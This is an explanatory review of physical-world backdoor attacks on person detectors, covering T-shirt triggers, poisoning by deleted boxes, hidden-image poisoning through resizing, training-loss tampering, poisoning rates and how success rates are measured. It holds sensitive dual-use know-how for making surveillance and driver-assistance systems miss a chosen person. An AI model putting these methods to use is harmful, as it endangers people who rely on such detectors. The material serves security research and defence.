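# Physical-world backdoor attacks on video person detectors

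## Person detectors and backdoors

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that finds objects in an image and marks each with a box, a label and a score. A person detector is an object detector that has "person" among its labels. Surveillance systems, driver-assistance systems and robots run such detectors on live video. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In a physical-world attack, the trigger is a real object in front of the camera, such as a printed T-shirt. The effect that matters most for people is cloaking, in which the detector draws no box around the person with the trigger but detects everyone else as usual.

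### From video frame to boxes

A detector of this kind processes video as a series of still images. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a drone whose detection module processes about 30 frames a second and passes its results to a tracker, a separate component that follows objects from frame to frame. For each frame, the detector outputs a list of triples (b, c, s), where b = (x, y, w, h) gives the position, width and height of a box, c is a class from a fixed list, and s is a confidence score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, for instance 0.5, and the system drops every box that scores below it. A person whose score falls below the threshold therefore disappears from the output, even if the network still detects something at that spot.

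Detectors produce their list of boxes in one stage or two. The best-known one-stage family, YOLO, began with *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015). The original version resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and runs a single network over it once. It divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it. Each cell outputs two boxes and one set of class probabilities. Each box has a confidence value, which combines the probability that the box contains an object with an estimate of how well the box fits. Multiplying that value by the probability of "person" gives the box's score as a person. The whole image yields 98 candidate boxes, most of which score below the threshold.

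A two-stage detector first finds regions that might contain an object, then classifies them. In Faster R-CNN, the standard example, a shared set of layers turns the image into a map of visual features. A small region proposal network slides over this map and scores a set of template boxes at each position, commonly nine (three sizes in three shapes). The score, called "objectness", rates whether a box contains an object or only background. The few hundred highest-scoring boxes go to the second stage, which assigns each a class and adjusts its edges. Two-stage detectors have traditionally been more accurate and slower than one-stage detectors, though Gammelli and colleagues note that recent YOLO versions have closed much of the accuracy gap.

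Both designs tend to produce several boxes for the same person, and removing the extras requires measuring how much the boxes overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the correct box around a person is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 square pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000 square pixels, so their IoU is 0.67.

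The standard clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, sets to zero the score of every other box whose IoU with it reaches a preset limit, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. This makes cloaking harder, because a backdoor has to push all of the overlapping candidates below the threshold. If a trigger lowered the score of only the best box around a person, non-maximum suppression would keep the next-best box, and the person would still be detected. For this reason, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, rate cloaking as a harder goal than getting a detector to mislabel an object.

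Some newer detectors do not use non-maximum suppression. DETR, a 2020 design, and YOLO26, which Ultralytics released in January 2026, learn during training to output one box per object. Chakrabarty (2026), in *YOLO26*, lists non-maximum suppression in every main YOLO version up to 2025 except YOLOv10, and Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, say that most YOLO detectors still rely on it. A backdoor seems to have fewer boxes to suppress in a detector that outputs one per object. The main tests with people wearing triggers do not establish whether this is true, because they used YOLOv3, YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, all much older than YOLO26.

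### What accuracy figures measure

IoU also determines whether a detection counts as correct. Under the most common rule, a predicted box is correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a human annotator's box. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve.

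For example, a detector might output three boxes on a test set that contains two people. The first box scores 0.9 and fits one person exactly. The second scores 0.8 and marks a lamp post. The third scores 0.6 and is the shifted box from above, with an IoU of 0.67. Taking the boxes in order of score, the detector finds the first person at a precision of 1 and the second at a precision of 2/3, because two of the three boxes are then correct. Each person accounts for half of the recall, so AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. If the required IoU were 0.7, the third box would be an error and AP would fall to 0.5.

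Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. Researchers report it either at an IoU threshold of 0.5 or as an average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives much lower numbers. The YOLO26 models score 40.9 to 57.5 by the averaged measure on COCO, a benchmark of photographs with 80 object classes.

mAP is nearly useless for detecting backdoors because the test images do not contain the trigger. Even if they did, averaging over classes can hide a large drop in one class. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) gave a Faster R-CNN a backdoor that hides people and tested it on COCO images with the trigger pasted in. AP for "person" fell from 56.8 on clean images to 11.2, but mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9 to 36.1.

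### Backdoors and adversarial patches

The term "backdoor" in this sense goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, and other work of the same year. *BadNets* describes a model that performs well on ordinary inputs, including those its user has held back for testing, but fails on inputs with a property known only to the attacker, called the trigger. To build intuition, the paper describes two networks side by side. One performs the intended task, the other checks for the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture, but training on the right examples can make one network do both tasks. In a backdoored road-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was in the image.

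Like a backdoor, an adversarial patch can hide a person from a detector, but it works on a detector trained without tampering, so the attacker needs no access to the training data or process. The attacker optimises a pattern step by step until the detector's scores for a person carrying it drop sharply. Researchers have printed such patterns on cardboard and T-shirts, and detectors have failed to report the people carrying or wearing them. Because the optimisation determines how the pattern looks, the pattern is often garish, and it is often specific to the model it was made for.

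Unlike an adversarial patch, a backdoor requires access to the training data or the training process, but the attacker can then use almost anything as the trigger, including a shirt from an ordinary shop or a company uniform. A patch exploits fine details of one model, so turning, folding or distance can spoil it, whereas a backdoored detector has learned from examples to react to the trigger, much as it learned to recognise people.

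Ma and colleagues gave rough figures for the difference in 2022, using the attack success rate (ASR), which for cloaking is the share of tested frames or objects in which the detector misses the triggered person. They quote 64% indoors and 47% outdoors for an adversarial T-shirt against YOLOv2, and report 90.5% and 99.3% for their own backdoor on YOLOv3. The videos and detectors differed, as they point out, so the figures are better evidence of which method succeeds more often than of the size of the gap. The two methods can also be combined. In a 2023 attack on YOLOv5, Qian and colleagues optimised the pattern on a T-shirt and planted a backdoor for it at the same time, which required control of the training.

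### Three points of entry

How much an attacker can do depends on how they gain access. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) distinguish three routes: bought or outsourced data, outsourced training, and pretrained models.

Training a detector takes thousands of images in which someone has drawn a box around every object, and companies often pay others for this work. A malicious supplier controls only the images and annotations they deliver, not the architecture, the training settings or anyone else's data. Checking the annotations takes a lot of work, which helps the supplier avoid detection. A street scene may hold dozens of boxes, and one missing box looks like an annotator's mistake.

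The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs varies widely. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, fooled a face recogniser in over 90% of cases with around 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000, without knowing anything about the model. Chan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the images to hide people from a detector. The type of detector also matters. With 3% poisoned data and no control over training, Ma and colleagues did not get satisfactory cloaking from the two-stage Faster R-CNN.

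Outsourced training gives the attacker far more control. The user hands over the data and a description of the network, and gets back a trained model. Gu and colleagues let the attacker do anything in between, such as add poisoned samples, change the learning rate, or even set the network's weights by hand. The 2025 study by Ma and colleagues also lets the attacker change the loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error during training. The returned model must still have the architecture the user specified and reach the user's target accuracy on test images that the attacker never sees. A competent backdoor easily meets the accuracy requirement because it doesn't change normal performance.

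The third opening is the pretrained model, which a user downloads and then fine-tunes, that is, trains further on a smaller dataset of their own. Whoever made the model controlled everything up to the download. After that, in the version that Gu and colleagues describe, the user's own clean data takes over, and the backdoor has to survive the extra training. (The attacker whom Ma and colleagues describe in 2025 is stronger, and can also manipulate the data for this later training.)

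Backdoors often partly survive retraining on clean images. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored detector for American road signs on clean Swedish ones. The resulting model scored 74.9% on normal images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, a modest drop. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned COCO models on the clean and smaller PASCAL VOC dataset. Backdoors that changed an object's class mostly faded, with an ASR of 14 to 18% afterwards, but those that hid people kept an ASR of 63% on Faster R-CNN and 51% on YOLOv3. Chan and colleagues' explanation is that classes such as "tv" differ somewhat between the two datasets, which breaks the learned link between trigger and class, while people look much the same in both. If that is right, fine-tuning a person detector on more pictures of people does little to disturb the backdoor.

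### From road signs to T-shirts

The first experiments with detectors concerned road signs. Gu and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on 8,612 images of American traffic, after pasting a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto some of the signs. They tested a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as triggers. With each one, the detector labelled more than 90% of stop signs carrying the trigger as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images stayed within three points of the normal 90%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the model with the bomb trigger. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck to it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that a detector could learn a trigger from pasted pictures and respond to a physical version of it.

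For some years after that, work on physical triggers was mostly about faces. Chen and colleagues had already used a pair of reading glasses as a trigger in 2017. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic study, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and seven objects, among them sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and clip-on earrings. The attack succeeded when the system identified the wearer as a person the attacker had chosen. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the objects achieved this in at least 95% of test photographs on two of the three networks tested. Earrings achieved it in only 69% on one of those networks and 58% on the other, because face recognisers rely on features near the centre of the face and earrings hang at the edge. The attack also needed 15 to 25% of the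 training data to be poisoned, which would be hard to hide from a careful buyer.

None of this made anyone disappear. A face recogniser has to name somebody, and the backdoored sign detector still drew a box around the stop sign. Detectors allow other kinds of failure, and Chan and colleagues sorted them into four types in May 2022:

- In an object generation attack, the detector reports an object that is not there, such as a person on an empty road.
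- In a regional misclassification attack, the trigger changes the class of the object next to it.
- In a global misclassification attack, one trigger changes the class of every object in the image.
- In an object disappearance attack, the detector reports no box for the object with the trigger. This is cloaking.

The names have lasted, with small changes. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from detectors, still works with misclassification, disappearance and generation.

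Cloaking real people was harder than generating false ones. Generation succeeded more than 95% of the time with 10% of the images poisoned, while cloaking succeeded 55 to 80% of the time with 20% poisoned, depending on the detector and the dataset. Chan and colleagues suggest that a network learns what a trigger looks like more easily than it learns that the trigger cancels out a person. They also ruled out the possibility that the trigger worked merely by covering part of the body, since it hid fewer than 5% of people from detectors without a backdoor. In the backdoored models, the scores of hidden people averaged below 0.22, compared with above 0.75 for people without the trigger. The hidden people scored so far below the 0.5 threshold that lowering it slightly would not have made them detectable.

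All the triggers in these tests were digital, mainly a small chessboard pattern pasted into the image. Chan and colleagues wrote that their attacks would carry over to the physical world, but they did not test this. A pasted chessboard always has the same size in pixels and the same sharp edges, while clothing on a walking person varies in both size and sharpness.

Four months earlier, in January 2022, Ma and colleagues had already released the first version of their T-shirt study, which tested clothing as a trigger. They believed it was the first study to achieve cloaking with a backdoor. The closest earlier attack made a detector label a person holding an umbrella as a traffic light. Ma and colleagues used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear as the trigger, bought online for about $3.50, and filmed volunteers wearing it in 19 videos, indoors, outdoors and in a crowded canteen. The same shirt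 in other colours was not supposed to set off the backdoor. The 2022 version covered outsourced training and pretrained models, and the 2025 conference version added attackers who supply only data.

The field has stayed small since then. *BadDet+* (2026), which presents stronger versions of the misclassification and disappearance attacks, cites four earlier works that propose backdoors for detectors and only one that offers an effective remedy.

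## How a detector learns to miss a person in a certain T-shirt

To build the backdoor they tested on video in 2025, Ma and colleagues filmed three volunteers, indoors and outdoors, wearing the bear T-shirt in blue and in other colours. They cut the videos into still images and drew a box around every person except the one in the blue shirt. They then mixed the resulting 502 poisoned samples, about 3% of the training data, with 14,041 ordinary photographs from PASCAL VOC.

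### What training does with a missing box

The effect of the 502 images comes from the way detectors learn from boxes. For each training image, the network scores many candidate boxes, and the training procedure compares these with the annotators' boxes. A candidate that closely overlaps a "person" box is a positive example, so training raises its person score. A candidate that overlaps no annotated object is a background example, so training lowers its scores for all classes. The procedure treats a person whom nobody boxed the same as an empty wall. If the network gives the unboxed wearer of the blue shirt a high person score, training counts this as a false alarm and lowers the score.

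To reduce its errors on people with and without boxes, the network has to learn an exception for the blue shirt. Lowering its scores for all people would cause errors on the thousands in the rest of the data who have boxes. The other people in the poisoned images help to narrow the exception. They all have boxes, although they stand in the same places, in the same light and in front of the same camera, and some wear black or yellow versions of the shirt. The blue shirt is therefore the only thing that reliably predicts a missing box.

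The exception was strong enough to override what the detectors had already learned. YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 started from weights trained on COCO, so both could detect people before the poisoned training began. After it, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 97.9% of frames on average over the 16 videos that show the trigger. YOLOv4 missed the wearer in 98.6% and CenterNet in 99.0%. (These figures include the effect of 50 further poisoned images, taken in poor light and from farther away.)

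The backdoor hardly changed performance on ordinary photographs. AP for "person" on clean VOC images was 88.7 for the backdoored YOLOv3 and 89.2 for the clean one. The backdoored versions of YOLOv4 and CenterNet scored slightly higher than the clean ones. A buyer testing on these images would therefore not have noticed the backdoor, even by checking AP for "person" instead of mAP.

### Why Faster R-CNN mostly still detected the wearer

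Trained on the same poisoned data, the two-stage Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in only 14.26% of frames on average, and two videos from the entrance of an underground car park, at 89% and 81%, raised that average. In the other 14 videos, the rate averaged about 4% and never exceeded 12%. A third video from the same entrance, with the same listed distance, angle and lighting, had a rate of 5%, and Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also don't report how often a clean Faster R-CNN misses people in these videos, so some of the misses at the dim entrance may be unrelated to the backdoor.

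Ma and colleagues attribute the general resistance to the detector's first stage, the region proposal network. For each training image, this network considers thousands of template boxes, nearly all of them background. To keep the background from outweighing the objects, training uses only about 256 boxes per image and draws the background ones at random from those that barely overlap any annotated object. As the 2022 version of their study explains more clearly, a person without an annotated box becomes part of this background, and the random draw rarely includes them. The network therefore gets few training examples that label the wearer as background.

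*Faster ILOD* (2020), a paper on adding new classes to a detector, gives counts that show how rarely training may teach a detector to treat an unannotated person as background. In an image of a horse and a person, both annotated, 26 template boxes count as objects. If the person's annotation is removed, four of these join a pool of 7,476 background boxes. If the training sample consists of the 22 boxes on the horse and 234 from the pool, it has about a 12% chance of including any of the four.

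YOLO detectors do not draw such a small random sample, so the boxes on an unannotated person affect training every time the image appears. CenterNet predicts where the key points of objects lie instead of using template boxes. It learns from every position in the image, including those on the wearer, so an unannotated wearer also affects its training every time.

Earlier research on careless annotation supports this explanation. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) reports that training the region proposal network with missing labels did not significantly change the detector's performance. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also describes Faster R-CNN as the more robust design when many objects lack labels. According to *Faster ILOD*, Faster R-CNN lost only 5% of its performance in an earlier experiment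 that removed 30% of annotations. A design that tolerates accidentally missing labels also seems to tolerate deliberately removed ones, at least in small numbers.

This explanation is probably incomplete, however, because it covers only the first stage. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* points out that the second stage handles far fewer regions, so an unannotated object among them strongly affects its training. The second stage also decides the final class. If the first stage keeps proposing the wearer as a possible object, the second should often be trained to label that region as background, and this alone could hide the wearer. But the detector mostly still found the wearer, and Ma and colleagues do not discuss why.

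### What control of the training adds

An attacker who runs the training can control which background examples the detector learns from. Ma and colleagues reused the same poisoned images and changed the training of Faster R-CNN in two ways. They added a loss term that made the network's internal features for the wearer resemble those for a blank patch in the same place. They also made sure the region proposal network regularly trained on the wearer as an example of background.

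The average attack success rate rose from 14% to 94%, and was at least 83% in every video. In two additional videos from a crowded canteen, it was 100%. Clean accuracy was the same for the clean and backdoored models, at 79.8 mAP.

A two-stage detector therefore gives some protection to a company that buys annotated images and trains its own model, but little to one that sends its data to an outside party and gets back a trained model.

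### Blue cloth with a bear on it

Ma and colleagues wanted the backdoor to respond to the blue cloth and the bear print together. Their tests give fairly good evidence that it responds to the colour and weaker evidence that it responds to the print.

To check that the detector had not simply learned to ignore certain people, the researchers used test videos in which nobody wearing the trigger had appeared in the training images. In a separate test with CenterNet, five students stood together in shirts of the same design, one blue and four in other colours, and took turns wearing the blue one. CenterNet missed whoever wore it and detected the other four. It also missed a student who wore the blue shirt back to front, with the bear still in view. The evidence from this test is a few still images with no success rate, but it agrees with the videos.

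The backdoor responds specifically to the blue shirt because training included cover samples, which are correctly labelled images of something similar to the trigger. The black and yellow shirts had the same cut and the same bear as the blue one, but the labels included boxes around their wearers. A network that treated the bear alone as the trigger would have made errors on all of these images. Black and yellow were the only contrasting colours in training, yet the detectors also found people in other colours, such as red. The network had apparently learned that the shirt must be blue, rather than memorising black and yellow as exceptions.

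Blue cloth alone did not hide the wearer either. When the wearer walked away from the camera, so that the bear was out of sight, the detector found them in more than 99% of frames.

To test the effect of the print, Ma and colleagues bought three more blue T-shirts with pictures other than the bear and filmed each in a short video. The detector missed the wearer in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames.

Ma and colleagues attribute this accidental cloaking to a gap in the cover samples. The training images showed the bear on cloth of several colours, but the cover samples included no blue shirts with other pictures. A network could fit these images well by learning either "blue shirt with a bear" or "blue shirt with some cartoon on the chest". Ordinary photographs of people in blue clothes are evidence against the broader rule, but few of them are likely to resemble the trigger closely. How far the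 backdoor extends to other prints therefore depends partly on chance. Ma and colleagues expect that cover samples with other prints would remove the effect, but they did not test this.

Accidental cloaking puts uninvolved people at risk if they happen to wear a similar shirt. It could also help a defender, who might activate the backdoor with something close to the trigger without knowing the exact one. An attacker could probably make accidental cloaking less common by using more varied cover samples.

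The trigger does not have to be a T-shirt. Ma and colleagues also used a hat in a preliminary trial, but published only a video demonstration of it. They chose T-shirts for the main study because a guard may ask someone to take off a hat but will rarely ask them to take off a T-shirt.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

Anyone who looks at an image altered by missing-box poisoning can notice a person without a box. *TransCAB* (2022), a study by largely the same group, removes this evidence. The wearer of the blue shirt does not appear in its poisoned images, and everyone who does appear has a correct box.

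The method exploits the way training software shrinks images. A phone photograph may be thousands of pixels wide, while YOLOv4 commonly takes images of 416 by 416 pixels. Common shrinking methods calculate each new pixel from only a few of the old ones. An attacker who knows the shrinking method and the final size can alter just those pixels, so that the large image shows one scene and the small image another. In *TransCAB*, the two scenes are the same except that the wearer appears only in the small one. The boxes fit everyone else in both versions. After shrinking, the wearer has no box, so the detector learns to treat the wearer as background, as described above.

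Very few of these images were enough for YOLOv4. Two randomly selected sets of 20 images among 14,041 (0.14%) gave average success rates of 59% and 94% over 16 videos. Three sets of 20 that the researchers chose more carefully gave 90 to 94%. Because the network just receives an ordinary image with a missing box, the 3% in the 2025 study was probably far more than YOLOv4 needed.

CenterNet needed more poisoned images than YOLOv4 for the attack to reach a similar success rate. At the same input size, a set of images that produced a 95% success rate on YOLOv4 produced only 36% on CenterNet. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the rate on CenterNet reached 98%.

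*TransCAB* also reports a success rate of about 93% on Faster R-CNN with 20 poisoned images, but this is for misclassification, so it does not contradict the resistance to cloaking described above. In the misclassification version, the wearer had a box labelled "dining table". A labelled box is a positive example, and Faster R-CNN balances positive and background examples more evenly than the one-stage detectors do, so it learned the false label quickly. CenterNet, which had learned cloaking well, did not reach 80% for misclassification even with 0.5% of the data poisoned. This reversal is good evidence that the choice of training examples matters, and it means that cloaking is not always the harder attack, contrary to what Ma and colleagues assumed in 2022.

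Correct boxes on bystanders help confine the backdoor to one person, as one failed variant shows. The researchers hid the image of the wearer in unrelated photographs and kept those photographs' original boxes, which no longer matched anything in the picture after shrinking. The trained YOLOv4 still missed the wearer about as often as before, but when the wearer was in view, it also missed other people and, in most cases, objects such as bicycles. Everything near the trigger in the poisoned images had lacked a proper box, so the network had learned to treat all of it as background.

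Random resizing weakens this attack because the hidden image appears only when the software shrinks the picture in the way the attacker expected. *TransCAB* recommends resizing each image to a random intermediate size and then to the size the detector needs. The first step mixes the altered pixels with their neighbours, so the second no longer selects them. *TransCAB* reports that experiments confirmed this, but gives no figures, and notes that the hidden image may survive in a few cases if the intermediate width and height are whole multiples of the final ones. Training at an unusual input size also works, but an attacker can cover the three common sizes for YOLOv4 with about 60 images.

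Detecting the poisoned images was much harder than disabling them. *TransCAB* applied three published detection methods to 34 poisoned and 34 normal images. Depending on the method and its settings, between 29% and 100% of the poisoned images passed as normal. The method that missed the fewest poisoned images also rejected 56% of the normal ones.

Resizing does not protect against ordinary missing-box images, because they contain no hidden picture. Looking at the images after shrinking covers both attacks, because the unboxed person is then visible in either case.

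### Whether poisoned data is enough

*BadDet+* seems to contradict these results. It finds that poisoned data alone is unreliable for making objects disappear, and that an attacker has to interfere with the training itself. Of the data-only attacks it tested, the one closest to the T-shirt study puts a trigger on objects in the training images and deletes their boxes. On COCO, this attack hid 35% of triggered objects from FCOS, a one-stage detector, and 40% from Faster R-CNN, but 97% from DINO, a transformer-based detector.

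*BadDet+* strengthens the attack by adding a training penalty that applies only to predicted boxes overlapping an object with the trigger. The penalty is close to zero while the box's score for the object's true class is below a set level, and grows as the score rises above it. Because the penalty applies to every such box, it also suppresses the next-best boxes.

With the penalty and half of the images poisoned, the backdoor hid 97% of triggered objects from FCOS and 98% from both Faster R-CNN and DINO. Clean mAP fell by about one point on FCOS and Faster R-CNN. On DINO it fell from 50.4 to 44.4, which a careful buyer might notice.

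In tests on traffic signs with the trigger at random positions, raising the poisoning rate made the box-deleting attack more successful but lowered clean accuracy, and the attack did not match the penalty method at any poisoning rate. Success with the penalty rose steadily as the share of poisoned images increased from 1% to 30%, and peaked between 30% and 75%. The poisoning rates for the two methods are not directly comparable, because *BadDet+* counts images with one poisoned object for its own method and individual objects for the box-deleting attack.

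The table below compares data-only attacks that delete boxes. It includes the 2022 tests by Chan and colleagues, whose disappearance attack targets one chosen class, here people.

| Study | Trigger | Objects to hide | Poisoned data | Detector and share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | T-shirt, on video | people | 3% of images | YOLOv3, YOLOv4, CenterNet: 98–99%; Faster R-CNN: 14% |
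| Chan and colleagues | small pasted pattern | people | 20% of images | YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN: 55–80% |
| *BadDet+*, COCO | pasted square, 4–24 pixels | any class | about 25% of eligible objects | FCOS: 35%; Faster R-CNN: 40%; DINO: 97% |
| *BadDet+*, traffic signs | pasted square, 4–24 pixels | any sign class | about 25% of eligible objects | YOLOv5: 65% at fixed positions, 17% at random ones; Faster R-CNN: 4% |

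A T-shirt is a much larger trigger than the square in *BadDet+*. The square's side is a tenth of the object's shorter side, so it covers at most 1% of the object's box. On a standing person 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, the square would be 6 pixels across and cover a third of a percent. A T-shirt covers most of the torso, which gives the network far more to learn from. The shirt is also always in roughly the same place on the body. The YOLOv5 results suggest that a consistent position helps the attack, because the success rate fell from 65% to 17% when the square could be anywhere on the sign.

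The backdoors also differ in how many classes they have to hide. Ma and colleagues needed the trigger to hide only one class, "person". In *BadDet+*, the same small square has to hide objects from any of the 80 classes in COCO. Chan and colleagues tested a small trigger that had to hide only one class, and their success rate falls between the other two.

Faster R-CNN is the only detector that both Ma and colleagues and *BadDet+* tested. In both studies, deleting boxes hid few objects from it, while interfering with the training hid nearly all of them. However, Chan and colleagues hid most triggered people from Faster R-CNN by poisoning 20% of the images, without interfering with the training. Its resistance to box deletion in the T-shirt study may therefore depend partly on the low poisoning rate of 3%.

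The findings for the other detectors are compatible. They suggest that deleting boxes alone can teach YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet to ignore people with a large, distinctive trigger, but that the method becomes unreliable when the trigger is tiny and has to work on every class. No experiment has varied only one of these conditions, so it is unclear whether trigger size, the number of classes or the type of detector matters most. The general claim in *BadDet+* that disappearance attacks require control of the training is stronger than its own results support. With DINO on COCO, deleting boxes worked as well as the penalty, though it lowered clean mAP by 12 points. On traffic signs with the trigger at fixed positions, deleting boxes hid 94% of the signs and lowered clean mAP by only three points.

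*BadDet+* offers a partial explanation for the weak results elsewhere. Detectors make so many background predictions for every image that the few falling on a poisoned object have little influence on training. By this account, one-stage detectors should also have trouble learning the backdoor, and FCOS did. Whether a detector has one stage or two is therefore only a rough guide to its vulnerability.

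### Newer detectors

Besides the four detectors in the T-shirt study, only YOLOv5 seems to have been tested on video with a worn trigger. Qian and colleagues ran that test, and according to Ma and colleagues, its videos mostly showed a single person. No one seems to have run a comparable test on later YOLO versions, transformer detectors or open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever objects the user names in a text prompt.

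The closest evidence for transformers comes from *BadDet+*, where DINO was the detector most easily poisoned by missing boxes. Like DETR and YOLO26, DINO learns to output one box per object. If it was vulnerable because it has fewer boxes to suppress, the other two could be equally vulnerable, but this would need to be tested. The triggers on COCO were also pasted squares, so the results may not carry over to a walking person in a printed shirt.

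The evidence for open-vocabulary detectors is also digital. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2025) attacked Grounding DINO, which combines DINO with a language model, and a similar detector, GLIP. Their attacker adapts the detector to a customer's images without changing its original weights. The backdoor is contained in a small set of added parameters that influence how the detector processes the image and the text. The trigger is a patch pasted on the object, a tenth as wide and as high as the object's box. The attacker optimises the patch's pattern during training.

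In the disappearance tests on Grounding DINO, the patch cut average precision (AP) for the target class by more than half on five of six datasets. On one vehicle dataset, AP fell from 83 to 7. Raj and Arora warn against relying on attack success rate here, because several models scored 100% even though the trigger barely changed their AP. This can happen when a model suppresses the target class whether or not the trigger is present.

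The backdoor can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In a misclassification test, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 4% when the user asked for "A Bus" instead of "Bus". Raj and Arora think an attacker could probably fix this by training on several phrasings. Detectors such as YOLOv3 take no prompt, so the T-shirt experiments did not measure this effect.

*VFACamou* (2026) describes outdoor videos of a person wearing printed adversarial textures, with changing poses, angles and distances, and evaluates them on YOLOv8, a newer model, as well as older detectors. None of the detectors had a backdoor, so the results do not show how a backdoored YOLOv8 would behave. But the work demonstrates that this kind of filming is practical, and a similar test with a backdoored model and an ordinary T-shirt would provide much of the missing evidence.

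## How success is measured in video

Each success rate for the T-shirt backdoor is the share of video frames in which a detector missed the wearer. The rate depends on the footage used and on what counts as a miss. It differs from the chance that someone can walk past a camera without ever being detected.

### The two sets of videos

Ma and colleagues shot 19 videos with an iPhone 11, each in one continuous take at 60 frames a second. Seventeen of them last between 6 and 22 seconds each, and the two from the canteen total about 8 seconds. The full set has roughly 11,800 frames, or a little over three minutes of footage.

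In the three indoor videos, two or three people sit one or two metres from the camera, and the wearer turns around or stands up and sits down again. One video shows two people walking along a corridor, and in another the camera swings around two people standing face to face. Five videos show groups of two to six people on open ground, four show the ramp of an underground car park, and three show a basketball court with more than ten people. The averages exclude the car park video in which the wearer walks away from the camera. The people in these scenes knew about the experiment, but in the canteen only the wearer did.

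The other main study with a worn trigger, *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023), progressed to real video in three stages. The detector was YOLOv5 and the trigger was a picture of a human face. The researchers first pasted the face onto people in COCO photographs, scaling it to each person's size. The camera can't be moved in an existing photograph, so they then used 3D modelling software to build a virtual world where they could set distance, angle, light and rain exactly. Its computer-generated people wore the face on a T-shirt in settings such as a studio, a corridor, a factory and a trail. Finally, the researchers printed the face on a real T-shirt and filmed nine videos with a phone, three in a corridor and six on a rooftop, with three of the rooftop videos filmed in rain.

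Tests in the virtual world can isolate the effect of a single condition. In the videos by Ma and colleagues, the scenes differ in distance, light, movement and number of people, so a difference in results between two scenes has no single obvious cause. The virtual tests seem to be small, however. Every success rate that Qian and colleagues report for them is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests about 24 images per condition. A different result on one image would then change the rate by about four percentage points.

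### What counts as a miss

Ma and colleagues count a frame as a miss if no "person" box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the wearer's true box.

Under this rule, a badly placed box also counts as a success for the attacker. Suppose the wearer's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 90 tall around the head and chest. The IoU is 0.45, so the frame counts as a miss, even though a guard watching the screen would see a box on the person. Ma and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

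They don't give the confidence threshold either, and a higher threshold makes any attack look more successful. The effect is probably small for a strong backdoor, since the hidden people in the tests by Chan and colleagues scored far below any usual threshold.

Detectors also miss people for ordinary reasons, and only a clean detector run on the same footage can show how often. Qian and colleagues ran a clean YOLOv5, which missed the wearer in 0.6 to 5.0% of frames, depending on the video. Ma and colleagues give no such baseline. A baseline would hardly change the meaning of a 98% success rate, but ordinary misses could account for most of the low rates of the Faster R-CNN trained on poisoned data alone.

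It is also unclear which frames Ma and colleagues counted. In one indoor video, the wearer turns through a full circle. They write that the detectors found the wearer whenever the bear was out of sight, yet CenterNet's success rate for this video is 100%. Both statements can be true only if the count leaves out the frames in which the wearer's back is to the camera. The video with the moving camera raises the same problem because the camera starts behind the wearer. If the count leaves out such frames, the rates measure only how reliably the backdoor works while the trigger is visible, and they overstate how well it hides a wearer who turns around.

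### Averages by scene

The table shows the average success rate, in percent, for each scene. The three one-stage detectors learned the backdoor from poisoned data alone. Faster R-CNN appears twice, once with poisoned data alone and once with the altered training described in the previous section.

| Scene (number of videos) | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN, data only | Faster R-CNN, altered training |
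|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, seated (3) | 90.5 | 94.7 | 100 | 4.0 | 89.2 |
| Corridor (1) | 98.1 | 100 | 91.4 | 1.6 | 98.7 |
| Moving camera (1) | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 3.8 | 97.4 |
| Open ground (5) | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 5.3 | 95.0 |
| Car park entrance (3) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58.4 | 100 |
| Basketball court (3) | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 3.0 | 88.5 |
| Canteen (2) | 100 | 100 | 100 | not reported | 100 |

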